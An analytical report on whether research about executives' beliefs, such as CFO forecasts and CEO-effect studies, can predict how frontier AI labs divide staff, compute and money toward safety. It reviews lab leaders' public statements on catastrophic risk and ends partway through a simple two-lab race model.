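# Limits on using research about executives' beliefs to predict how AI labs allocate resources to safety

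## What does research on executives' beliefs claim, and how would it apply to AI labs?

A frontier lab is a company, or a unit of one, that develops the most capable general AI models. Examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which is a unit of Alphabet. Each lab must divide its researchers, computing power ("compute") and money among making models more capable, turning them into products, and safety work, which is the research, testing and engineering meant to keep models from doing harm. The safety share is the part of a lab's staff, compute or money that goes to safety work.

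The share of a lab's resources that goes to safety can differ widely between staff, compute and money. In a hypothetical lab with 1,000 technical employees, 100 work on safety, or 10% of technical staff. If those 100 people run small experiments while their colleagues train large models, they might use only 2% of the lab's compute. A forecast of the lab's safety share therefore means little unless it specifies which resource is being measured and what total the share is taken from.

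Outsiders seldom see a lab's internal budget, so they may try to infer its spending from what its leaders believe. Several leaders have said publicly that advanced AI might cause human extinction. A leader's catastrophe belief is how likely they think it is that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster. If executives' beliefs shape how their companies spend money, then a lab whose chief executive takes catastrophe seriously should have an unusual safety share, presumably a large one.

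Economists and management scholars have studied the premise of that argument for decades, relating top managers' beliefs, and more loosely their identity, to their firms' investment and other policies. Most of this research draws on large, publicly traded American companies. Applying it to frontier labs involves transfer, which means using a finding from one population of firms to predict what happens in another. How far a finding transfers depends a good deal on how researchers arrived at it.

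### Forecasts from finance chiefs

The simplest way to learn whether beliefs affect investment is to compare executives' forecasts with what their firms later spend. *Expectations and Investment* (Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer, 2016) does this using a quarterly survey of chief financial officers (CFOs) that John Graham and Campbell Harvey of Duke University began in July 1996. From 1998 on, Graham and Harvey consistently asked each CFO to forecast the percentage change in the company's earnings, capital spending and several other items over the next twelve months. Some CFOs chose to identify themselves, so Graham and Harvey could match their answers to company accounts.

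The matched sample has 1,133 firm-year observations from the first quarter of 2005 to the last quarter of 2012. (These published dates take precedence over the conference slides that Gennaioli and colleagues presented in June 2015, which give the same count but an end date one year later.) The firms are non-financial and had positive earnings in the preceding year. They are also large, with median assets of about $2 billion, roughly ten times the median in Compustat, the standard database of US company accounts.

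The theory behind the test fixes the sign of the effect in advance. A firm adds capital as long as the owner expects the additional capital to earn more than it costs to install, so investment rises with expected earnings. Since the CFOs answered in percentage changes, Gennaioli and colleagues rewrote this as a relation between growth rates:

$$\text{planned investment growth} \approx \mu \times \text{expected earnings growth} + (1-\mu) \times \text{growth of the capital stock}$$

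with $\mu$ greater than zero. The expectation in the formula is whatever the decision-maker in fact believes, and nothing requires it to be rational.

In the aggregate data, which cover 56 quarters, each additional percentage point of expected earnings growth was associated with about 0.6 points more planned investment growth. For individual firms, it was associated with 0.4 points more growth in planned investment and 0.6 points more in the investment that followed. The relation weakened but remained when the researchers controlled for share prices, credit conditions, cash flow and measures of uncertainty. With a full set of such controls, the firm-level figure for actual investment fell from 0.6 to 0.36.

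The relation between CFOs' expectations and investment can be reliable on average and still help only a little in predicting what a particular firm will do next year. In the aggregate series, expected earnings growth and recent asset growth together accounted for 66% of the variation in investment plans. Within individual firms, the same two variables accounted for about 10% of the variation in plans and about 5% of the variation in actual investment growth. One standard deviation in CFO forecasts was 19 percentage points, which at a coefficient of 0.6 corresponds to about 11 points of investment growth, while the standard deviation of investment growth itself was 53 points.

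Causation could also run the other way, since a firm that plans to invest heavily may expect higher earnings because of the investment. Gennaioli and his co-authors answered that new plant rarely pays off within twelve months, and that investment was also correlated with CFOs' optimism about the US economy, which one firm's plans can hardly influence. They did not try to separate beliefs from the facts that prompted them. A CFO who expects a good year usually has orders on the books, so the coefficient reflects both the belief and the opportunity behind it.

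However, CFOs' beliefs were partly mistaken. They were consistently too optimistic after profitable years and too pessimistic after bad ones. According to slides by Gennaioli and colleagues, when a firm's earnings rose by one percentage point of assets, its earnings growth over the next year slowed by about six points on average, but its CFO expected a slowdown of about one. This is evidence that firms invest based on what their managers believe, not only on the facts.

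### Overconfidence, read from share options

Few executives fill in surveys under their own names. Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, inferred what chief executives believed from what they did with their own money. Their sample covers 477 large listed US companies between 1980 and 1994.

Companies pay chief executives partly in stock options, which are rights to buy the company's shares at a fixed price. Executives cannot sell these options, and their salary and reputation already depend on the company, so a cautious executive exercises the options once the share price has risen far enough. Malmendier and Tate therefore classified chief executives as overconfident if they persistently exercised options later than a benchmark for a cautious executive, held options until they expired (typically after ten years), or habitually bought more of their company's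 stock. On average, the late exercisers earned no significant extra return over the S&P 500 index by waiting, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that they knew something the market did not.

In this model, an overconfident executive overestimates the return on investment by a percentage $\Delta$. If $R(I)$ is the true expected return on an investment of size $I$, he believes the return is $R(I)(1+\Delta)$. Each additional dollar earns less than the one before, so with an interest rate of zero, he should stop when the last dollar returns exactly one dollar, $R'(I)=1$. He wants to stop when the last dollar seems to him to return one dollar, but its true return is then $R'(I)=1/(1+\Delta)$. If he overestimates by 25%, he wants to invest until the last dollar returns 80 cents.

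An overconfident chief executive invests as much as he wants if his company has enough cash and safe borrowing capacity. Otherwise he would have to issue new shares, which he thinks the market undervalues, so he holds back and invests more whenever cash comes in. Investment should therefore follow cash flow more closely in firms with overconfident chief executives, especially in those that depend on issuing shares. Malmendier and Tate found both patterns.

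Their result is about how strongly investment responds to available cash, and it does not show that overconfident executives simply invest more. In the model, an executive who overrates the company's existing assets even more than its new projects invests too little, because he thinks issuing shares would sell part of those assets for less than they are worth. Overconfidence can therefore raise or lower spending, depending on what the executive is wrong about and how much cash the firm has. Cash is a moderator here, meaning a feature of the firm or setting that changes the size or direction of an effect.

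Inferring beliefs from behaviour can also mislead, because other traits may produce the same behaviour. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) compared the option-based measure with detailed assessments of chief executives' personalities. Executives who exercised their options late had many of the characteristics that people associate with overconfidence, but they also scored lower on general ability. Less able chief executives also ran firms whose investment followed cash flow closely. A less able executive might hold options too long because he has not worked out when to exercise them, and might treat incoming cash as a budget to spend up to, whatever he believes about future returns.

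### Managers who change firms

Another line of work leaves open what is in the manager's head and measures how much of a firm's conduct goes with the person. The difficulty is that a manager who spends a whole career at one company cannot be told apart, statistically, from the company. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, got round this by following top managers who worked at more than one firm. They estimated equations of roughly the form

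$$\text{policy} = \text{year} + \text{firm} + \text{controls} + \text{manager} + \text{error}$$

where the "manager" term, or manager fixed effect, is a constant that travels with the person. If firms borrow more whenever a certain executive is in charge, at one company and then at the next, the estimate assigns the difference to the executive. Bertrand and Schoar concluded that manager effects explain a significant part of the differences between firms in investment, finance and organisation, and they described the patterns as managerial "style". Later work with the same design, in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* (2020), extended the result to how strongly a company's shares move with the market.

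But few executives change firms, and those who do may differ from those who stay. *How Much Influence Do CEOs Have on Company Actions and Outcomes?* (Wernicke, Sajko and Boone, 2022) applied the mover design to ratings of corporate social responsibility between 1992 and 2015, using 48 moving chief executives at 92 firms. The method can produce significant manager effects as an artefact when it estimates so many constants from so few observations, and the paper cites early work by Jarosiewicz and Ross on this danger. *Revisiting managerial "style"* (Jarosiewicz and Ross, 2023) tried to replicate Bertrand and Schoar's own study, with outcomes that included borrowing and research spending.

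Another objection is that boards often replace the chief executive and change the company's course as parts of one decision, so the new course coincides with the new chief executive's arrival without being caused by it. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) therefore studied departures whose timing the board had not chosen, those due to death, illness or ordinary retirement. They found that firms' investment and financing policies changed no more after these departures than they usually do. This conflicts with Bertrand and Schoar's result, because larger changes would be expected if each chief executive brought a strong personal style.

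If boards that want expansion appoint executives who are inclined to expand, an executive's outlook still predicts expansion at firms whose boards select leaders this way. Forecasters would have no reason from this to expect the same relation at a company founded by its chief executive.

### How large is the CEO effect?

The manager studies lead to a summary number that turns up constantly in arguments about leadership. The CEO effect is the share of the variation in an outcome, across firms and years, that statistically goes with who is chief executive. To compute it, a researcher takes an outcome such as return on assets (profit divided by total assets) for many firms over many years, and explains it with indicator variables for the calendar year, then for the industry, then for the firm. Each step raises $R^2$, the proportion of variation explained. Last come indicators for the individual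 chief executives, and the increase at that step is the CEO effect:

$$\text{CEO effect} = R^2(\text{year, industry, firm, CEO}) - R^2(\text{year, industry, firm})$$

Researchers call this sequential analysis of variance, or ANOVA. The alternative, multilevel modelling, treats years as nested within chief executives, chief executives within firms, and firms within industries. It estimates how much variance arises at each level and takes the CEO effect to be the CEO level's share of the total. Under either method, a chief executive adds to the effect when their results are consistently above or below the level expected from the year, industry and firm. A chief executive whose results fluctuate around that level adds little.

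Quigley and Hambrick (2015), in *Has the "CEO Effect" Increased in Recent Decades?*, used 18,467 firm-years of data from 1,015 US companies and 2,732 chief executives between 1950 and 2009. In their multilevel model, the share of variation in return on assets associated with the CEO rose from 13.8% in 1950–1969 to 17.8% in 1970–1989 and 22.9% in 1990–2009. ANOVA gave lower figures that also rose, from 7.8% to 15.7%. Over the same periods, the firm's share in the multilevel model fell from 44.4% to 18.1%, and the industry's share fell from 12.1% to 1.8%. More than half of the variation in the last period remained unexplained.

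By the time that paper was in print, Markus Fitza had published an argument that such estimates mostly reflect chance. Quigley and Graffin (2017) summarise his 2014 study in order to rebut it, in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*. Fitza first used ANOVA to find an ordinary CEO effect of 17.7%. He then replaced every firm's return on assets with a random number, kept the real firms and chief executives, and reran the analysis a hundred times. Chief executives cannot influence random numbers, yet the CEO effect still averaged 13.3%. Subtracting the part that chance alone could produce left between 3.9% and 5.0%.

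This happens because most chief executives appear in the data for only a few years, and the average of a few random numbers rarely equals the overall mean. If each executive has a separate constant, the constants absorb these chance differences. In pure noise, each additional constant explains on average about one $n$th of the variation in $n$ observations. Quigley and Graffin's reconstruction of the sample has 20,348 firm-years, 1,399 firms and 3,627 chief executives. The executives therefore add 2,228 constants to those already used for the firms, which would explain about 10.9% of the variation (2,228 divided by 20,348) by chance. Quigley and Graffin's simulations with random data gave 11.0%.

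Quigley and Graffin accepted Fitza's simulation but disputed the conclusion. They used adjusted $R^2$, a standard correction that subtracts what additional variables would explain by chance. With that correction, the CEO effect was 13.0% in the real data and zero in the random data. Multilevel modelling produced a wider gap, with 21.8% in the real data and 0.1% in the random data. Their reply succeeds against the particular kind of chance that Fitza simulated, in which each year's draw is independent.

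Luck in business often lasts longer than a year. A new chief executive may benefit from a predecessor's product or, like Mary Barra at General Motors, inherit a recall. Quigley and Graffin conceded that their method does not remove events that happen to coincide with somebody's whole tenure, but they thought such luck most likely cancels out over many people, since it hides real differences as often as it creates false ones. That reasoning holds for an average, but the CEO effect is a share of variance, and the variances of independent influences add up. If luck over a tenure is unrelated to ability, it widens the spread between chief executives and so inflates the estimate.

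Fitza (2017) argued in reply, in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, that the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from chance under more realistic assumptions about how chance affects performance, whichever estimation method one uses. Published estimates of the share of variation in profits attributable to CEOs range from nearly zero to more than a fifth. The difference comes mainly from assumptions about luck that persists over time.

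Whatever its true size, a CEO effect includes the influence of judgment, skill, contacts, taste and luck, so it does not measure the effect of beliefs alone. Quigley and Hambrick note that the method does not identify which qualities make a given chief executive different. The CEO effect still gives a rough upper limit on how much beliefs matter, because stable differences in chief executives' beliefs cannot explain more of the variation between firms than all the differences between chief executives combined.

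### Social responsibility, an outcome closer to safety spending

Profit is a poor stand-in for a budget decision because executives don't simply choose it. It also depends on customers, competitors and interest rates. Wernicke and colleagues therefore studied corporate social responsibility, meaning voluntary policies that go beyond what the law requires and benefit people other than the owners. Safety work at an AI lab fits much of that description, and corporate social responsibility is the closest match to safety work among the outcomes for which these studies have computed a CEO effect.

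The ratings came from two providers, KLD and Asset4. The KLD sample covered 1,199 chief executives at 819 US firms between 1993 and 2015, and the Asset4 sample covered 380 at 298 firms from 2004 on. The CEO effect was 29.8% in the KLD sample and 30.3% in the Asset4 sample. It varied little by subject. Estimates ranged from 21.2% to 28.3% across separate ratings for community, diversity, employees, environment, products and human rights, and when strengths and failings were measured separately.

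Those figures come from a technique named "CEO in context", which compares each chief executive with their predecessor. If a company scores 5 under one leader, 10 under the next and 12 under a third, the average is 9, so the usual methods credit the second leader with a deviation of 1. The newer technique starts from the first leader's score and credits the second with an increase of 5. This is arguably fairer to her. But if the score was already rising because of a programme that somebody else began years earlier, the technique also credits her with the continued rise.

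A comparison with profit shows that the choice of technique matters more than the choice of outcome. In the table, the ANOVA and multilevel figures for return on assets are Quigley and Hambrick's for 1990–2009. The 38.5% is Wernicke and colleagues' report of a result from Hambrick and Quigley's 2014 paper, which introduced the newer technique. The right-hand column gives Wernicke and colleagues' own results for the KLD ratings.

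| Method | CEO effect on return on assets | CEO effect on social responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| CEO in context | 38.5% | 29.8% |
| Multilevel model | 22.9% | 22.3% |
| Sequential ANOVA | 15.7% | 12.7% |
| Movers plus other chief executives at the same firms | no figure | 15.3% |
| Movers only | no figure | 6.8% |

Samples and statistical corrections differ between the columns, so small gaps between them are not meaningful. The ratings show no sign that chief executives have a much clearer effect on things they can decide than on things that happen to them, though one might expect this. Within the right-hand column alone, the most generous method gives an estimate more than four times as large as the strictest.

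Wernicke and his co-authors also addressed the objection about boards. In 359 successions that followed a death, a health problem or a natural retirement, they found a CEO effect of 26.9%, close to the 29.8% for the full sample. This is good evidence that boards' choices do not create the whole effect. It is weaker evidence against the problem of drift, since a company's ratings can keep rising whether the last chief executive died or was dismissed. It also does not overturn the result of Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, who studied investment and financing and tested whether policies changed more than usual.

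The CEO effect was 32.7% in industries where executives have wide latitude and 27.0% where they have little. It was also larger in firms with plentiful spare resources than in firms with few, by a similar margin. CEOs' beliefs and temperament probably account for part of the effect, but not in a simple way. In the earlier research that Wernicke and colleagues review, narcissistic CEOs had better ratings and hubristic ones had worse, though an outsider might easily mistake one trait for the other.

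The ratings also don't measure spending. KLD analysts record which of a set of strengths and failings a company has, and the researchers subtract the number of failings from the number of strengths. A firm with six strengths and four failings scores 2, whatever it spent. Chance can also affect which failings come to light, although Wernicke and his co-authors maintain that it does not affect how far a firm engages in social responsibility. The equivalent for an AI lab would be a scorecard of safety practices, and a lab could score well while devoting a small share of its resources to safety, or badly while devoting a large share.

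### What a prediction about labs would need

None of this research covered AI labs, and the most recent sample described above ends in 2015. Using it to forecast the share of a lab's resources that goes to safety requires four conditions. The leader's beliefs must be measurable, they must affect spending in a known direction, and the leader must be able to act on them. The resulting allocation must also be measurable, or nobody can estimate how beliefs relate to spending or check a forecast.

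The survey of finance chiefs sets a demanding standard for measuring belief. Every quarter, the CFOs gave a numerical forecast of a quantity with an agreed definition over a fixed period, and a year later researchers could compare the forecast with the result. A lab leader's belief about catastrophe is a probability that the leader may never have written down, for an event with no agreed boundaries and often no date. Nobody can check it against outcomes in time to be useful. Researchers would have to infer it from conduct, as Malmendier and Tate did, but those two had a theory of how a cautious executive handles stock options, and there is no comparable theory of how a lab leader who fears catastrophe behaves.

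The direction of the effect was easy to predict in the CFO study, because higher expected profit is a reason to invest more under almost any account of what firms are for. It was harder to predict for overconfidence, where the direction depended on cash and on which assets the executive overrated. It is harder still for a belief that one's own product might destroy the world. That belief could lead someone to put more people on safety, or to hurry so that a less careful rival does not get there first. The corporate studies include no belief of this kind, so they can't be used to estimate the size of its effect or even its direction.

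The literature has most to offer on the link between leaders and decisions, but its estimates vary widely. The CEO effect on social responsibility ranges from 6.8% to about 30%, depending on the method, while Fitza would put the effect on profit close to zero. In the American data, the effect is somewhat larger when CEOs have more latitude, and researchers have also compared privately held companies with listed ones. An AI lab may give its chief executive more freedom than a typical listed company does, or it may constrain them through investors, a parent company or a board with unusual powers. Published averages do not show which is true of a particular lab.

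Companies report capital spending in their accounts, so Gennaioli and colleagues could look it up for each firm and quarter, and others could check their figures. Accounting rules don't define a line for AI safety. Before relating a leader's beliefs to the share of resources a lab gives to safety, a researcher would have to decide which employees, computing jobs and expenses to count, get the figures from the labs, and make sure that the labs had counted in the same way.

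## Can outsiders tell what lab leaders believe?

The finance chiefs in the Duke survey answered in confidence, so they had little reason to distort their forecasts. Outsiders have no comparable survey of the people who run frontier labs. They know what those leaders believe about catastrophe from interviews, testimony, essays and signatures on open letters, all made with an audience in mind.

Lab leaders might overstate or understate their worry about AI because different audiences reward different messages. A researcher who fears AI may prefer to work for a chief executive who shares the fear. Investors may hear a warning as a boast about how powerful the product will be, or as a reason to expect lawsuits. Legislators who believe the warning may pass rules that burden the lab, or rules that burden its smaller rivals more. The same leader might overstate their worry at one time and understate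 it a few months later, so researchers can't correct for the distortion with a fixed adjustment.

Observers disagree even about which way lab leaders' public statements are usually biased. Some critics think the leaders exaggerate the danger to promote their products or to steer regulators. The journalist Lovely, in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, objected that if this were so, the heads of other technology giants would be spreading the same fear. Among the current leaders of those firms, he found only Elon Musk saying explicitly that AI poses an existential risk. But a company that sells chips or advertising may gain nothing from a message that helps a start-up raise money. David Krueger, an AI researcher on the review panel of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), suspects that lab leaders understate the danger. In a comment published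 with the index, he complained that chief executives still aren't telling people how urgent the risk is.

### Statements by five leaders

The Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collects leaders' statements as evidence for its reviewers, and Lovely has compiled his own list. The table draws on both. Its last column refers to a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published in 2023. The signatories called for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

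| Leader | Up to 2016 | 2023 | 2024–2025 | On the Institute's list of signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence (2015) | The worst case is "lights out for all of us" (January) | Living through the arrival of superintelligence will feel "impressive but manageable" (2025) | Yes |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | | AI could help people make bioweapons within two to three years (July); 10–25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe (October) | Declines to give a figure (November 2024); AI could threaten millions of lives (2025) | Yes |
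| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | | The world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change (October) | AI could be "terribly destructive", and deception by AI is "incredibly dangerous" (2025) | Yes |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI is humanity's "biggest existential threat" (2014) | The chance that AI kills everyone is above zero (September) | 10–20% chance that AI "goes bad" (2024) | No |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid (2016) | | Next year's systems pose no existential risk; deception is a longer-term, theoretical one (2024) | No |

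Only Amodei and Musk gave numerical ranges, which are similar but may cover different outcomes. In Lovely's transcript, Amodei's 10–25% combined several dangers: a model going wrong by itself, misuse by people or states, conflict between states, and society failing to cope. Extinction could be a small part of that figure. Musk did not define "goes bad", and neither man, as quoted, gave a time frame.

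A signature on the 2023 statement is even less precise. Someone could sign it in good conscience whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%. Musk did not sign, although he had been issuing warnings since 2014, but two of xAI's co-founders did. In October 2025 another open letter went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. According to the Future of Life Institute, fifteen current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have signed it, but none of those labs' corporate leaders has. Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese lab Z.ai, did sign. A leader who fears catastrophe may still oppose a ban, so a missing signature does not show indifference.

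Zuckerberg's public statements are mixed too. His reassurance in 2024 covered the systems that labs would be working on over the following year, and he told an interviewer that he lies awake worrying that an untrustworthy government or company might control a very powerful AI. But he has played down the danger of AI escaping human control since 2014, when he invited Musk to dinner to argue him out of his fears. Outsiders can reasonably conclude that Zuckerberg worries less about extinction than Musk, Amodei or Hassabis, but they have no good basis for deciding whether Hassabis worries more than Altman.

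### Why Altman's tone changed

In May 2023 Altman urged senators to introduce federal licensing and outside audits for AI. In May 2025 he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. People often cite these two statements as evidence that he stopped believing AI is dangerous.

Both remarks are about policy, though, and neither includes a probability. Someone could turn against licensing without changing his estimate of the risk of catastrophe, for instance because he had come to worry more about foreign competitors. The reversal may also be smaller than it looks. Humanloop, a software company, blogged about a conversation with Altman in May 2023 and removed the post at OpenAI's request. In the archived text that Lovely quotes, Altman wanted rules for future models but thought that regulating or banning existing ones would be a big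 mistake.

His remarks on the danger itself did soften. Shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November 2023, he said he did not think humanity would go extinct. In a September 2024 essay, the only risk he named was disruption to jobs. That December, he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people in all areas, would matter less than most people expected. He added that many of the safety concerns he and others had raised applied to a later stage, superintelligence.

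Altman may have changed his mind. Millions of people had used ChatGPT without a catastrophe, and his December remark gives a reason for expecting the danger later without denying it. But a real change of mind should show up before every audience at roughly the same time, and his statements varied by audience from the start. When senators asked him under oath in May 2023 about his worst fears, he did not mention extinction, yet within weeks he signed the extinction statement. His estimate is unlikely to have moved so far so fast, so this contrast is better evidence of an audience effect than his two testimonies, because he gave both of those to Congress.

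Lovely puts most weight on incentives. As the labs grew, their founders had to answer to investors, lawyers and regulators, and he thinks fear of regulation mattered most. Amodei's tone changed around the same time. In October 2024 he published a long essay on how well AI might turn out, and in November he said that the last thing anyone wanted was to slow down. Similar pressures might well lead the leaders of competing labs to change their tone at the same time. But they were also watching the same technology develop, so their beliefs could have changed together, which would look the same from outside.

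Later statements were not consistently more reassuring. In 2025 Amodei called an international AI summit in Paris a "missed opportunity" and asked for more urgency, and that November OpenAI described the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development. The Future of Life Institute points out that they attached heavy conditions. Well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would all have to stop at once on terms that others could verify, and no company promised to go first. A leader can make such an offer without giving up much, whatever they believe.

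Altman probably tailored his statements to his audiences. It is much harder to tell whether his beliefs also changed, because OpenAI's commercial stakes and its experience with the technology grew over the same years.

Older statements may be more trustworthy, because less money depended on what the labs' founders said in 2015. Lovely would bet that what they said a decade ago was close to what they then thought, and an employee at one lab told him that in private the concern is usually genuine. But Altman was assembling OpenAI in 2015, and he emailed Musk that they would "aggressively support all regulation", according to a lawsuit that Musk later dropped. Musk had already called AI the biggest existential threat to humanity, so Altman had reason to tell him this even in private. Even if the old statements were sincere, they are poor evidence of what a leader believes when setting this year's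 budget.

### Leaders' statements in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index comes closest to systematically rating what leaders say. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six domains. One indicator, "Extreme-Risk Transparency & Engagement", covers whether leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and raise them with people outside the company.

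The experts graded that indicator only as part of a domain called Information Sharing. The domain has nine other indicators, including whether a company publishes its model's standing instructions, has signed the European Union's code of practice and has answered the Institute's own questionnaire. Each expert chose how to weight the ten indicators and gave each company one letter grade for the whole domain. Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+ and xAI a D. xAI's grade was low despite Musk's long record of warnings, and a lab whose leaders said nothing about extinction could in principle do well.

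A separate grade for leaders' statements would still measure how openly they talk about danger, not what they believe. A chief executive who thinks the risk is negligible would score badly for saying so and well for issuing warnings anyway. The Institute also has its own position. It organized the October 2025 letter on superintelligence, and endorsing that letter is another of the ten indicators.

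The evidence that the Future of Life Institute collects for the experts is more useful than the grades. In its November 2025 sheet, the institute noted that Anthropic's leaders raise extreme risks regularly and unprompted, while OpenAI's do so sometimes and Meta's rarely. Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind discuss these risks often, but the leadership of its parent company does not. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said at the Paris summit that the biggest risk could be missing out. A researcher could use such notes to build a rough scale of how often leaders mention catastrophe, though the results would partly depend on how often interviewers ask about it.

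In its key findings for 2026, the Future of Life Institute called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. The finding concerns reassuring public messages that did not match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. The institute did not compare leaders' fears with safety budgets, so the finding does not show whether more frightened leaders spend more on safety.

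### What one survey question can hide

Asking executives directly does not solve the problem if the question is vague. In June 2023 Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of Yale University polled 119 chief executives at an online summit, including the heads of Walmart, Coca-Cola, Xerox and Zoom. CNN's Egan reported in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* that 34% thought AI could destroy humanity in ten years and 8% thought it could do so in five. The other 58% said this could never happen and they were "not worried". On a separate question, 42% said the potential catastrophe was overstated and 58% said it was not.

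"Could" covers any probability from one in a million to near certainty. Chief Executive's *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future* describes the same 42% as people who "expected it might" happen, which sounds much more pessimistic. The categories Egan reports also leave gaps. An executive who saw a 2% chance and wasn't worried would not fit any of them, nor would one who expected the danger to arrive in thirty years.

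The published percentages do not show how each executive answered both questions, so the 42% who thought AI could destroy humanity and the 42% who called the danger overstated could be the same people, entirely different people, or anything in between. If all 119 executives answered both questions, at least 16% of them, about 19 people, must have said both that they were not worried and that the danger was not overstated, because 58% gave each answer and the two groups add up to 116%. These executives may have taken "catastrophe" to mean something short of extinction, or they may not have thought hard about either question.

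By the same arithmetic, since 87% said the opportunity in AI was not overstated, at least 29% must have seen both a threat to humanity and an opportunity as large as people claimed. An executive with both beliefs has a reason to hold back and a reason to invest, and a forecaster could not tell from the answer about extinction alone which reason would prevail.

The sample also has limits. Fortune (2023) reported that attendance was by invitation. Sonnenfeld and Tian (2023) reported that 200 chief executives attended the summit, so about 60% of them answered. The poll took place only weeks after the extinction statement was in the news. Most of the executives named in the reports bought AI or sold products built on it, and did not set frontier safety budgets.

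### Founders chose beliefs, staff and strategy together

Some founders of frontier labs started them because of what they believed about AI, which would create a difficulty for outsiders even if they knew exactly what each leader believed. This difficulty hardly arises with CFOs, whose expectations rise and fall from quarter to quarter inside companies that already exist.

Altman published his warning about superhuman AI in February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI formally began. Amodei has written that Anthropic was founded on the principle that AI should advance "human progress, not peril". According to a passage that Lovely reproduces from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, DeepMind's founders refused to sell their lab without a guarantee that an independent ethics board would oversee any AGI they built. Zuckerberg objected to that condition. His company already ran a large social network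 when it took up AI research.

A founder who fears catastrophe will probably recruit people who share the fear, look for investors who tolerate it, and choose a strategy to match, such as trying to ensure that a careful lab builds the technology first. Each of these choices can affect the share of resources that goes to safety for years. Suppose labs with worried founders assign 15% of their technical staff to safety and other labs assign 5%. Of the ten-point gap, two points might come from the leader's current decisions and eight from the founder's early choices of staff and strategy. If the leader of a worried lab then lost the fear overnight, the share would fall to about 13%. A forecaster who attributed the whole gap to the leader's current belief would predict a fall to 5%, five times the actual change.

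This matters a great deal for predicting what happens when a leader changes their mind or leaves. It matters less for a guess about a new lab, because a worried founder is likely to bring the other things that usually accompany that worry.

Working on AI can also change what people believe about its dangers. People who build AI systems every day may become more alarmed by what they see or, if nothing terrible happens, less so. Their careers and shares also depend on the conclusion that continuing is acceptable. Safety research produces evidence about the danger, and OpenAI suggested in November 2025 that such research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down. Spending on safety research may therefore make a lab's leader more worried, if the team discovers a serious hazard, or calmer, if it solves a problem. A lab could then have a large safety budget and a relaxed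 chief executive, even though the chief executive's earlier fear led to the budget.

### What a usable measure would need

Researchers who wanted to survey lab leaders, as Graham and Harvey surveyed CFOs, would have to question them in private. A group of five well-known leaders is too small for anonymity to protect them, as it can protect 119 executives surveyed at a summit. A neutral body might instead keep the answers sealed for some years. Leaders could still refuse to take part, or answer cautiously in case a lawsuit made their answers public, as one did with Altman's email to Musk.

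The question would need a defined event, a deadline and separate estimates for separate causes, such as misuse by terrorists and a model that escapes control. It should also cover how much the leader thinks extra safety work would reduce the risk, because someone who is certain of disaster and sees no way to prevent it has little reason to pay for prevention. Since nobody can usefully score a forecast of extinction, researchers should add questions whose answers will be known within a year, such as whether a model will reach a stated level of skill at hacking. Comparing the leader's forecasts with the outcomes would show whether the leader tends to expect too much or too little, as it did with the CFOs' earnings forecasts.

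To track leaders' beliefs, researchers would need them to answer the same questions repeatedly. If Amodei says 10–25% one autumn and declines to answer the next, his estimate may have fallen, risen, or stayed the same while stating it became riskier. Researchers can learn more from a refusal when they know the exact question and who else refused.

Finally, researchers must record the belief before the lab sets the budget they want to explain. Amodei gave his range in October 2023, when Anthropic already had its staff and strategy, so the range cannot by itself explain how the lab had divided its resources up to then. The most informative records would start before a leader founds or joins a lab. For labs that already exist, researchers could ask leaders before each budget round and check whether changes in their answers come before changes in safety's share of staff, compute or money.

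## Does believing in catastrophe raise or lower safety spending?

Even with a perfect private survey of lab leaders, a forecaster could not easily tell whether fear of catastrophe raises or lowers a lab's safety budget. This problem hardly arises with earnings forecasts, because a firm that expects higher profits from new equipment collects those profits if it invests, and its own shareholders lose money if it has misjudged.

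A belief about catastrophe is much harder to check than an earnings forecast. Even a leader who is sure of the odds may count only a fraction of the harm when setting the budget, because most of the loss would fall on people who own no part of the lab. A lab that shuts down also remains exposed to a catastrophe caused by a rival, whereas a company can avoid the losses from a bad factory by not building it.

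A leader who fears catastrophe can thus want both more safety work and more speed. Mint's *AI labs' all-or-nothing race leaves no time to fuss about safety* (2025) described labs in this position, which had ideas for restraining wayward models but worried that using those ideas would put them at a disadvantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that some people have even argued for racing because of the risk of misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

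### A race between two labs

A small invented example shows how these reasons combine. Let $s$ be the fraction of a lab's compute that goes to safety, and $r$ the fraction that its leader expects the only rival to spend. The lab builds very powerful AI first, and so wins the race, with probability

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2} - k(s-r)$$

The constant $k$ measures how much safety work slows a lab down. With $k = 1$, a lab that spends ten points more on safety than its rival has a 40% chance of winning instead of 50%.

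Let $d$ be the probability of catastrophe if the winner did no safety work at all. Safety work lowers it in proportion, so the risk is $d(1-s)$ if the lab wins and $d(1-r)$ if the rival does. The leader values winning at $V$ and loses $L$ in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. The expected payoff is

$$U = pV - Ld\,\big[\,p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-r)\,\big]$$

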